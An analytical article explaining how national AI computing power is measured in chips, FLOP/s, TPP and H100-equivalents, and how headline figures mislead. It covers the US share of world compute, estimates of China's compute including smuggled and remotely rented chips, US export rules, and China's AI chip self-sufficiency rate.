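# Misleading headline figures for national AI computing power

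## How a country's AI computing power is measured

AI computing power, or compute, is the capacity of specialised chips to do the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, are much harder for a government to control. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), this is because people can easily share a dataset or a trained model, whereas chips are physical objects, large clusters of them use a lot of electricity, and very few companies can carry out the key steps in making them. Compute is also easy to express as a number.

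Governments and analysts compare countries, above all the United States and China, by the number of AI chips each has or makes, the operations per second those chips could perform, its share of the world total, and the money it spends. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) even makes total compute the first of four measures of a nation's power in AI; the other three are counts of advanced models. It defines sovereignty partly as the share of that compute that comes from the nation's own sources. All these figures depend on a few facts about the hardware.

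### What an AI chip consists of

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that a customer buys, which may hold several dies. Nvidia announced a rack of its Rubin chips in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, counting packages, which halved the chip count without any change in the hardware.

Inside the package, the logic die does the arithmetic. Manufacturers cannot make one much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers put several side by side. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to them, in stacks of memory dies that store the model's data and feed it to the logic dies. A thin layer of densely wired silicon, the interposer, connects the logic and the memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM, according to a 2026 analysis of Huawei's chips by Epoch AI,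 a research group that tracks AI hardware. Links carry data between packages. In a 72-chip Blackwell rack, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but only about 100 gigabytes a second to chips outside the rack.

Which of these parts limits speed depends on the task. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together. Each chip computes part of an update to the model, and the chips must combine their results before the next step can begin, so slow links between them leave the arithmetic units idle. Running a finished model for users (inference) has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for every byte it fetches from memory. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it has to read the model's weights (the stored numbers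 that make up the model) again.

In decode, a chip's memory speed can limit output far more than its arithmetic speed, as a rough calculation shows. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia's specification sheet. It can therefore read the weights about 48 times a second and generate at most 48 tokens a second for a single user. The arithmetic for one token takes roughly 140 billion operations, which the H100 could do 14,000 times a second, nearly 300 times as often as it can read the weights. Operators recover much of the unused arithmetic capacity by serving many users with each pass through the weights, though each extra conversation adds its own data to read.

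Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has built its 2026 products around this split. The Ascend 950PR reads memory at 1.6 terabytes a second and is meant for prefill. The 950DT, due at the end of the year, has the same logic dies but reads memory at 4 terabytes a second. The two chips therefore count equally in a total based only on operations per second.

Links between chips are even slower than memory. The 2026 essay *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the combined memory bandwidth of eight Nvidia B200s at 64 terabytes a second and their network bandwidth at 14.4.

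### Operations per second, precision and TPP

Arithmetic speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the maximum number of additions or multiplications a chip can theoretically do each second. National totals are often in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion FLOP/s.

A figure for computing power means little without the precision, which is how many bits each number takes up. Scientific simulation often uses FP64, which has 64 bits. AI developers mostly use FP16 and FP8, and FP4 on the newest chips, because models tolerate rounding well. A chip can do more operations per second when each number has fewer bits. For the matrix arithmetic that AI relies on, Nvidia's H100 can do 67 trillion operations per second at FP64, 989 trillion at FP16 and 1,979 trillion at FP8. One EFLOPS (a million trillion operations per second) could therefore mean nearly 15,000 H100s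 if measured at FP64, or about 500 at FP8.

Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for FP16, twice the figure above. The higher number applies only when the chip can skip half the multiplications because one of the inputs is zero. Analysts normally use the lower "dense" figure, which excludes this shortcut.

US officials needed a yardstick that would put different precisions on one scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, defines total processing performance (TPP) as follows:

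TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the datasheet figure in trillions of operations per second. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. Officials add up the result over all the processing units on a chip, use dense figures, and take whichever precision gives the highest score. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a score of 4,800.

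For the H100, FP16 gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and FP8 gives about the same result (1,979 × 8). FP64 gives only about 4,300, because the chip has little hardware for 64-bit numbers.

### From TPP to H100-equivalents

A TPP of 15,800 means little to most people, so analysts convert computing power into H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales*, a running database from Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

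Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, does not natively support FP8, so the comparison has to use FP16. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, relayed a report that the chip performs 800 trillion FP16 operations per second. Multiplying that by 16 bits gives a TPP of 12,800, or about 0.8 H100e (12,800 ÷ 15,800). According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, a system of 384 of these chips delivers 300 PFLOPS (300 thousand trillion operations per second). That is about 780 trillion per chip, close to the figure TrendForce relayed.

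The conversion gives some odd results. Epoch AI calls the Ascend 950 Huawei's most powerful chip, yet at 1,000 trillion FP8 operations per second it counts as only about 0.5 H100e, well below the older 910C. This is because the conversion weights operations by bits, so each of the 910C's 16-bit operations counts twice as much as an 8-bit one. A developer working in FP8 would have to run the 910C at 16 bits and would get better performance from the 950.

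FP4 causes a similar problem at the top of the market. Nvidia's B300 reaches 13,500 trillion operations per second at FP4, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 times that of an H100. It is equally correct to say that the B300 does nearly seven times as many operations for a developer who can use FP4 throughout, because the H100 has no FP4 mode.

The calculation leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, but the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* acknowledges that its forecasts of national compute are the same whichever of the two China buys. The Bureau of Industry and Security's later *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) accounts for memory by capping memory bandwidth as well as total processing performance (TPP).

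### What a single total can blur

Most totals describe chips' theoretical peak performance, and chips fall short of it by different amounts. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivered 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 in inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*. At that rate, a million 910Cs would match 600,000 H100s in inference, compared with 800,000 by peak performance. The shortfall can be larger in training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Much of the difference comes from software. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by Epoch AI, measured 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one model-serving program and 9,228 with another on identical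 Nvidia racks.

A total may also measure either the compute a country has installed (a stock) or what it makes or buys in a year (a flow). The two diverge quickly in a market that grows this fast. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that more than 15 million H100e of AI chips had been sold worldwide by then. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output in 2026 alone at 23 million H100e. Two countries can therefore differ much more in one year's purchases than in installed chips, at least for a while. Sales totals also include chips that are not in use, since delivered chips may wait months for a building and power, and Epoch AI does not subtract the ones that owners retire.

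A country's total also depends on whether compute is assigned by location, ownership or use. Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer. Malaysia hosts the compute, an American firm owns it and a Chinese firm uses it, so analysts could justifiably assign it to any of the three countries. Epoch AI keeps separate datasets for owners and users, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the compute that developers use for research, training and inference, whoever owns the chips. US licensing rules make similar distinctions. The January 2026 rule has one policy for buyers located in China and another for Chinese-headquartered firms elsewhere, and it requires exporters to list users in China who would access the chips remotely.

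Even a correct national total does not show how much computing power one developer can use to train one model. ChinaTalk's essay compares two invented countries that own 2 million H100e each. "Nvidiana" has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, which are tightly linked in a few data centres. "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million chips, nearly all of them weak. Only 50,000 are the newest kind, and these are scattered over several clusters. ChinaTalk concludes that only Nvidiana can train the next generation of leading models.

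Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued the opposite on a podcast, saying that AI is a parallel computing problem, so China can simply put four or ten times as many chips together. His argument has some merit. Huawei already links 384 chips in one high-speed system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack, and plans systems of 8,192. But in the larger systems the speed between two chips depends on how far apart they are, and Epoch AI found too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that size makes up for weak chips. ChinaTalk's claim that China "cannot" compensate this way probably overstates the case too. It is safer to say that doing so would be slower and much more expensive. ChinaTalk grants that total computing power matters more for spreading existing AI through an economy, where many small jobs run side by side.

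### Export controls and the compute gap

US export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the memory and machines needed to make them. Their stated aim, in the 2023 rule, is to limit China's ability to modernise its military, including with AI models that could help it design weapons. Outsiders can hardly observe whether the controls are achieving this, but they can estimate how many chips each country has, so the debate has settled on the ratio between American and Chinese compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security also used a comparison in January 2026, when it wrote that its conditions on chip sales should keep the buyer country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. IFP, which advocates tight controls, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it sold China no chips and nobody smuggled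 any, and less than 4 times as much if it approved the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed to sell there. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, proposed capping China's total compute at 10% of America's, though his later bill ties the limit to the best chips that China can make at scale.

### Five questions for any figure

The meaning of a national compute figure depends on what it counts and the unit it uses. Huang also said on the podcast that China makes "60% of the world's mainstream chips", which may well be true, but mainstream chips run car engines and washing machines and are no use for training a model. China's government publishes its national total in EFLOPS, and an EFLOPS figure can't be compared with others unless its precision is known.

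A share is meaningful only if the reader knows what it is a share of. For example, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, which compares two companies rather than two countries. Adding Google, Amazon and AMD to the American side would widen the gap, and adding Huawei's Chinese rivals would narrow it. The date also matters more than in most statistics, because a total from January can be badly out of date by December.

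An estimate's source and purpose don't make it false, but they help explain why one person quotes a stock and another a flow. Epoch AI compiles its sales data to study AI progress, IFP was arguing about which chips America should sell, and Huang wants to sell chips.

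## The claim that the United States holds three-quarters of the world's AI compute

The best-known split of the world's AI compute gives the United States about 75% and China about 15%. It comes from Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters, which are large groups of graphics processing units (the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells) working as one system. Epoch AI worded its finding narrowly, saying that as of May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of "global GPU cluster performance" and China came second with 15%.

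The three-quarters figure is a share of the clusters that Epoch AI knows about. Reports put the dataset's coverage at only 10 to 20% of world capacity, and a rough calculation also suggests low coverage. Later in 2025, a data centre company added up the dataset's Chinese clusters and got 400,000 H100e. If that was 15% of the total, the whole dataset came to about 2.7 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, and the world's stock tripled during that year, which suggests something like 10 million in May 2025. The dataset would then have covered at most about a quarter of the world's compute.

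A small sample can still give the right shares if it catches the same fraction of the compute in every country, but Chinese companies and local governments disclose little about their data centres. The Federal Reserve (2026) said the Chinese figures in its own charts should be treated as lower bounds. If Epoch AI had found Chinese clusters only half as often as those in other countries, correcting for that would raise China's share from 15% to 26% and cut America's from 75% to 65%.

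Others quoted the figure without these qualifications. In a December 2025 letter, the House select committee on China credited the United States with "roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing power", although the figure covered only known clusters. The Japanese bank MUFG wrote in *The AI Weekly* (2026) that the United States "currently controls" about 75% of frontier AI compute. But Epoch AI had reported only where the clusters were, and a foreign company can own or rent a cluster in the United States.

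### A second estimate, from customs records

The estimate of the American share has nevertheless held up well. In October 2026 Epoch AI published estimates based on customs records, which avoid the need to find each data centre. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so trade data can show where they go next.

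China's share fell from 15% to 10%, though a rise would be expected if the cluster dataset had mainly missed Chinese sites. Perhaps it missed even more of the American ones. Customs records may also omit some chips smuggled into China.

A Taiwanese reporter, 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, gave more detail from the same release. The American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the performance, so the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. (The article wrongly makes Epoch AI part of the University of Washington, so the details may deserve some caution.)

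### A ranking that counted data centres nobody had built

The cluster dataset has also produced much stranger numbers. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by the data centre company TRG Datacenters, used it to rank countries by "total AI computer power". The United States came first with 39.7 million H100e, followed by the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million. China was seventh with 400,000, behind India.

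These totals are impossible because they add up to about 79 million H100e across the ten ranked countries, roughly five times the 15 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026.

The explanation is that TRG Datacenters counted planned clusters. Epoch AI lists these alongside existing ones and marks each row as planned or not. For the countries near the top of the ranking, the largest planned clusters account for nearly the whole total:

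| Country | TRG Datacenters' total (million H100e) | Largest planned clusters in Epoch AI's dataset (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 |

South Korea's total comes from a single 3-gigawatt project planned for 2028. Half of the American total comes from a Meta campus that Epoch AI labels a rumour and rates "Unlikely".

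TRG Datacenters also seems to have counted some sites twice. Epoch AI lists each phase of a project in its own row, and the row for a later phase can include the earlier one. For the DataVolt project in Saudi Arabia, for example, it lists 300 megawatts for the first phase and the project's full 1.5 gigawatts for the second. TRG's Saudi total can be reproduced only by adding both rows.

The sizes of the planned clusters are rough estimates. Epoch AI usually calculated them from the planned power supply and the expected completion year, assuming that future chips will be more efficient. This method gives 20 million H100e for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, or 4 million per gigawatt, compared with about 0.9 million per gigawatt in OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025.

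Adding planned clusters to existing ones is especially unfair to China, because outsiders know so little about what it plans to build. The Federal Reserve was more careful, charting planned clusters separately and leaving China out of that chart.

### Counting China's chips by source

For China it is possible to start from the chips and add up every way of getting them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* did this in 2026 for compute up to about the end of 2025:

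| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Compute used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the easiest part to estimate, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Before October 2022, Chinese customers could buy the A100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. For the next year they bought the A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed to get round the first export controls by slowing the links between chips. After the US government closed that gap, Nvidia sold them the H20, which does about 15% as much arithmetic as the H200. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. ChinaTalk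 points out that this figure understates their usefulness, since the H20 has very fast memory and is arguably better than the H100 at running models for users.

Huawei chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese-made chips. The rest come from nine smaller suppliers, led by Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. ChinaTalk took these figures mostly from company reports and is fairly confident of the number of chips, but less sure that they perform as advertised.

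The figure for compute that Chinese firms use remotely is the largest and the least certain. ChinaTalk added up known projects abroad, above all a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered projects. It asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

The range for the total looks too wide. Its low end is the sum of the four estimates' low ends, and its high end is the sum of their high ends, so it covers the case in which all four estimates are badly off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a 90% range would be about 2.2 to 4 million H100e.

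### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling than ChinaTalk does: 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the number from both supply and demand. On the supply side, it counted nearly 300,000 H100e of chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing or been diverted. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of this. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Courts have yet to rule on many of the allegations.

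Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. It assumed that about a quarter is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This guess, the biggest source of uncertainty on the supply side, gives a central estimate of 530,000 H100e.

On the demand side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the chips each one sells and got about 700,000. The two results roughly agree. The agreement between Epoch AI and ChinaTalk is weaker evidence, because both drew on the same 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

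Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. But mismatches like this are common in trade data, and ordinary servers fall under the same customs code as AI servers.

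More recent evidence suggests that smuggling has grown. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. They argue that the servers must contain AI chips because those coming through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. They write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At OpenAI's ratio of compute to power, that would be about 1.3 million H100e, twice Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the underlying data, so outsiders cannot fully check the claim.

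Even the higher estimates of smuggled chips are small compared with the American total. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) compares 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

### Estimating from demand

A day after its count of chips, ChinaTalk published the second half of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which Nick Corvino made an estimate based on how much AI the country runs. Corvino estimated that serving China's users takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 H100e installed for this. Training needs another 128,000, a figure Corvino based on the disclosed size of a DeepSeek training run and guesses about how many such runs other labs do. The total is about 558,000 H100e.

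Corvino then divided by 20%, the share of all chips China has ever bought that are working at a given moment, and got 2.8 million. The two authors had not shared their numbers beforehand, and they take the match as a sign that their estimates are roughly right.

The estimate is weak evidence because it depends heavily on the 20% figure. Using 10% would give 5.6 million, and using 30% would give 1.9 million. The last step also seems to count idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs, and the 20% is meant to allow for idle chips too. Starting instead from the chips that are actually working, around 270,000 H100e on average, gives about 1.4 million. That would be well below the chip count, although Corvino may have missed some uses altogether and says the estimates for surveillance and military AI are especially shaky.

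Neither estimate relies on the Chinese government's official total in EFLOPS, which raises problems of its own.

### Hosted, owned and used compute

ChinaTalk's numbers make it possible to work out how much China's share depends on the definition:

| What counts as China's compute at the end of 2025 | H100e | Share of 20 million sold worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Owned, on Epoch AI's definition: legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.2 million | 6% |
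| Hosted: all chips in mainland China, including smuggled ones | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Used: hosted compute plus compute used remotely abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |

The first row follows Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought and leaves out smuggled chips. Smuggled chips have Chinese owners too, and counting them and chips from smaller Chinese brands would raise the owned share to at least the hosted share. Chinese companies also own some of the chips they use abroad.

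The American share changes much less. About 72% of the world's compute is in the United States. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and other American companies own some of the rest. The United States therefore hosted about eight times as much compute as China at the end of 2025, but only about five times as much as Chinese companies could use.

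The usefulness of the rented compute is disputed. A ChinaTalk essay questions whether Chinese companies can train large models on it, because of the delay in sending data long distances. This is unconvincing because the fast links that training needs are inside the cluster and work equally well wherever the developer is. A reader of the essay suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

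Until November 2026, US rules mostly did not restrict renting computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, explained that officials could have attached conditions to chip exports for foreign data centres but had not done so. They had few tools for data centres inside the United States, since selling a chip to a company there is not an export. Carnegie also suggested that the gap might be deliberate, because renting lets Washington see what Chinese companies are doing, earns money for American cloud providers, and gives the United States something to withhold later.

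On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions, but gave no estimate of how much compute is involved.

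The rule could reduce the computing power Chinese companies use without removing any chips from China. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused related loans. They add that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It forecasts that the American lead in 2027 would double from 6 times to 12 times if Washington strictly enforced its limits on renting and smuggling and withdrew licences for Nvidia's H200. If Washington took a more commercial approach and let Chinese firms rent from the big American cloud companies, the lead would fall from a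 peak of 7 times in 2027 to between 3 and 5 times by 2030, depending on how many chips China makes.

All the end-of-2025 totals are well out of date. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs, more than ChinaTalk found in all of mainland China at the end of 2025. Worldwide, the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued through 2026, the world would end the year with somewhat more than 50 million H100e, about 40 million of it in the United States and about 5 million in China. TRG Datacenters gave the same American total for 2025.

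China's number could also jump if a stockpile of chips in Hong Kong entered the mainland. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s are waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved large-scale imports. These chips equal about 600,000 H100e.

### How much compute a single developer has

At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100e, nearly as many as all of mainland China. Epoch AI derived this from the 1.9 gigawatts of data centre power that OpenAI said it had, and OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services leads to a similar estimate. OpenAI had about 400,000 H100e a year earlier and 100,000 the year before that.

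Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, a newsletter article based on visits to Chinese AI companies, cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. The estimate is about right if it covers only chips inside China. Counting the compute it also used abroad, the Chinese industry had about two-thirds more than OpenAI.

The other American labs had less compute than OpenAI, or at least not clearly more. Anthropic probably had over 1 million H100e and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about 5 million, more than any other company, but about half went to its cloud business, and some of the rest was used to select search results, videos and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab) together used less than half of the world's working AI compute.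 The rest probably went to smaller developers, to running open models that anyone can download, and to work outside language models, such as recommendation systems and biology.

A country's total can therefore stay the same while the compute behind its best models changes a great deal. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents. The deal added nothing to the American total but gave Anthropic perhaps a quarter more compute than it had a few months earlier.

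Comparable figures for Chinese developers are hard to find. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) so far covers only American labs. Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk, estimates that about twenty Chinese organisations share the 128,000 H100e used for training, with the five largest companies doing much of that training. The gap between the largest sites is also wide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

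The leading labs' share is likely to grow. Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15 to 20% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's stock roughly tripled. If both labs grew at OpenAI's rate and the world's stock kept tripling, a 20% share would reach 40% within two and a half years, even if the American share of world compute did not change.

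## China's AI chip self-sufficiency rate

A country with plenty of compute can still depend on others for its chips. Analysts measure this dependence with the self-sufficiency rate, the share of a country's AI chips that its own suppliers provide. China's rate has risen quickly by every published estimate. Jensen Huang says in an interview quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the US export controls. Forecasts of Chinese suppliers' market share in 2026 range from half to nearly nine-tenths, and opponents of the controls cite such figures as proof that the policy has failed.

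### The published figures

The American bank Morgan Stanley put the rate at 41% for 2025. Its April 2026 report *China's AI Accelerators* (Chan, Yu and colleagues) predicted 86% by 2030. The bank measures the rate by sales value. Its earlier forecast for 2030, described in index.vn's *Morgan Stanley forecasts China will self-supply about 76% of AI GPU chips*, was 76%, based on Chinese suppliers selling $51 billion of chips in a $67 billion market.

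Around the middle of 2026 the bank lowered its forecast of the 2030 rate to about 70%, according to 杨 in *大摩重磅报告*, but raised its forecast of Chinese chipmakers' sales. It now expected them to sell $64 billion, or 70% of a $91 billion market, up from $58 billion in the April forecast. The rate fell because expected imports grew much faster, from $9 billion to $27 billion.

Bernstein, an American research and brokerage firm, has a higher figure for 2025, 58%, and expects 93% in 2028. These numbers come from a forum post by gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, and the news site Aigazine gives matching dollar figures. The 58% corresponds to $16 billion of chips from Chinese suppliers, but Bernstein put Chinese demand that year at $37 billion, which would make the share 43%. Bernstein probably divided by the roughly $28 billion of chips that Chinese companies managed to buy, leaving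 out $9 billion of demand that nobody could supply. Measured against demand, its 2025 figure is almost the same as Morgan Stanley's.

The forum post also includes a rate of 104% for 2028. This is the value of the chips Chinese companies could make ($91 billion) as a percentage of China's demand for chips ($88 billion). The 93% is the share of that demand that Bernstein expects Chinese companies to win.

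The highest figure for 2026 comes from TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), which predicts that Chinese chips will take nearly 90% of the high-end market. Two months earlier, TrendForce predicted 79% for the whole AI server market, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026). The 79% consists of 56% for chip companies such as Huawei and Cambricon and 23% for chips that Chinese internet companies design for their own use. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a still earlier TrendForce forecast of 50% for 2026. Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026), in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, also gives a figure of just over half.

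| Source | Year | Rate | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | 41% | Value | Estimate |
| Morgan Stanley, April 2026 | 2030 | 86% | Value | Forecast |
| Morgan Stanley, mid-2026 | 2030 | about 70% | Value | Forecast |
| Bernstein | 2025 | 58% | Value, probably of chips bought | Estimate |
| Bernstein | 2028 | 93% | Value, as a share of demand | Forecast |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | 2026 | 79% | AI server market, probably units | Forecast |
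| TrendForce, August 2026 | 2026 | nearly 90% | High-end chips, probably units | Forecast |
| DIGITIMES, July 2026 | 2026 | over 50% | Unclear | Estimate |

None of these clearly measures performance, and a rate based on value also changes with prices. Chan and colleagues report that some Chinese vendors have begun cutting prices to win customers. If they sell the same number of chips for less, their share by value falls.

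Morgan Stanley discloses that it does and seeks business with companies its analysts cover. Its April report recommended shares in Cambricon and Iluvatar, two chipmakers that would gain if China's self-sufficiency rate rose as predicted. That is a reason to compare the forecast with others, such as Bernstein's, which is even higher.

### Fewer imports, higher rate

Most of the published rates come down to one formula:

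self-sufficiency rate = domestic supply ÷ (domestic supply + imports)

Suppose a country makes 30 chips a year and imports 70. Its self-sufficiency rate is 30%. If imports fall to 5 and production stays at 30, the rate rises to 86%, although the country now gets 65% fewer chips. If imports stayed at 70, the country would have to make 430 chips to reach 86%, and it would have 500 chips instead of 35.

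Bernstein's forecast for 2026 comes close to the case with falling imports. KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer* reports that Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to shrink to 8% and the Chinese share to reach about 80%. But Bernstein expected Chinese suppliers to provide only $19 billion of chips that year, up from $16 billion. If $19 billion is 80% of the market, the whole market is worth about $24 billion, which is $4 billion less than in 2025. Had imports stayed at their 2025 level, the extra $3 billion of Chinese chips would have raised the rate from 58% to just 62%. The rest of the rise comes from Nvidia's sales collapsing. (The figures may come from different editions of Bernstein's forecast, so the sums are approximate.)

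Chinese production then grew much faster than Bernstein had expected. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to rise 83% in 2026, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Could Fall to 10% of China AI Chip Market*, and China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports output more than doubling. Growth that fast can raise the self-sufficiency rate without any fall in imports. TrendForce gave Chinese suppliers 66% of the AI server market in 2025. If their sales grew 83% while foreign sales stayed the same, their share in 2026 would be 78%, close to TrendForce's forecast of 79%. This is a rough check because the 83% applies only to high-end chips, but it suggests that higher Chinese output explains most of the 2026 increase.

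Morgan Stanley's earlier forecast also passes this test. The bank put Chinese suppliers' 2024 chip sales at $6 billion, or 33% of the market, which implies about $12 billion of imports. Its forecast of a 76% share in 2030 implies $16 billion of imports. Imports would grow by about a third, while Chinese sales would grow more than eightfold.

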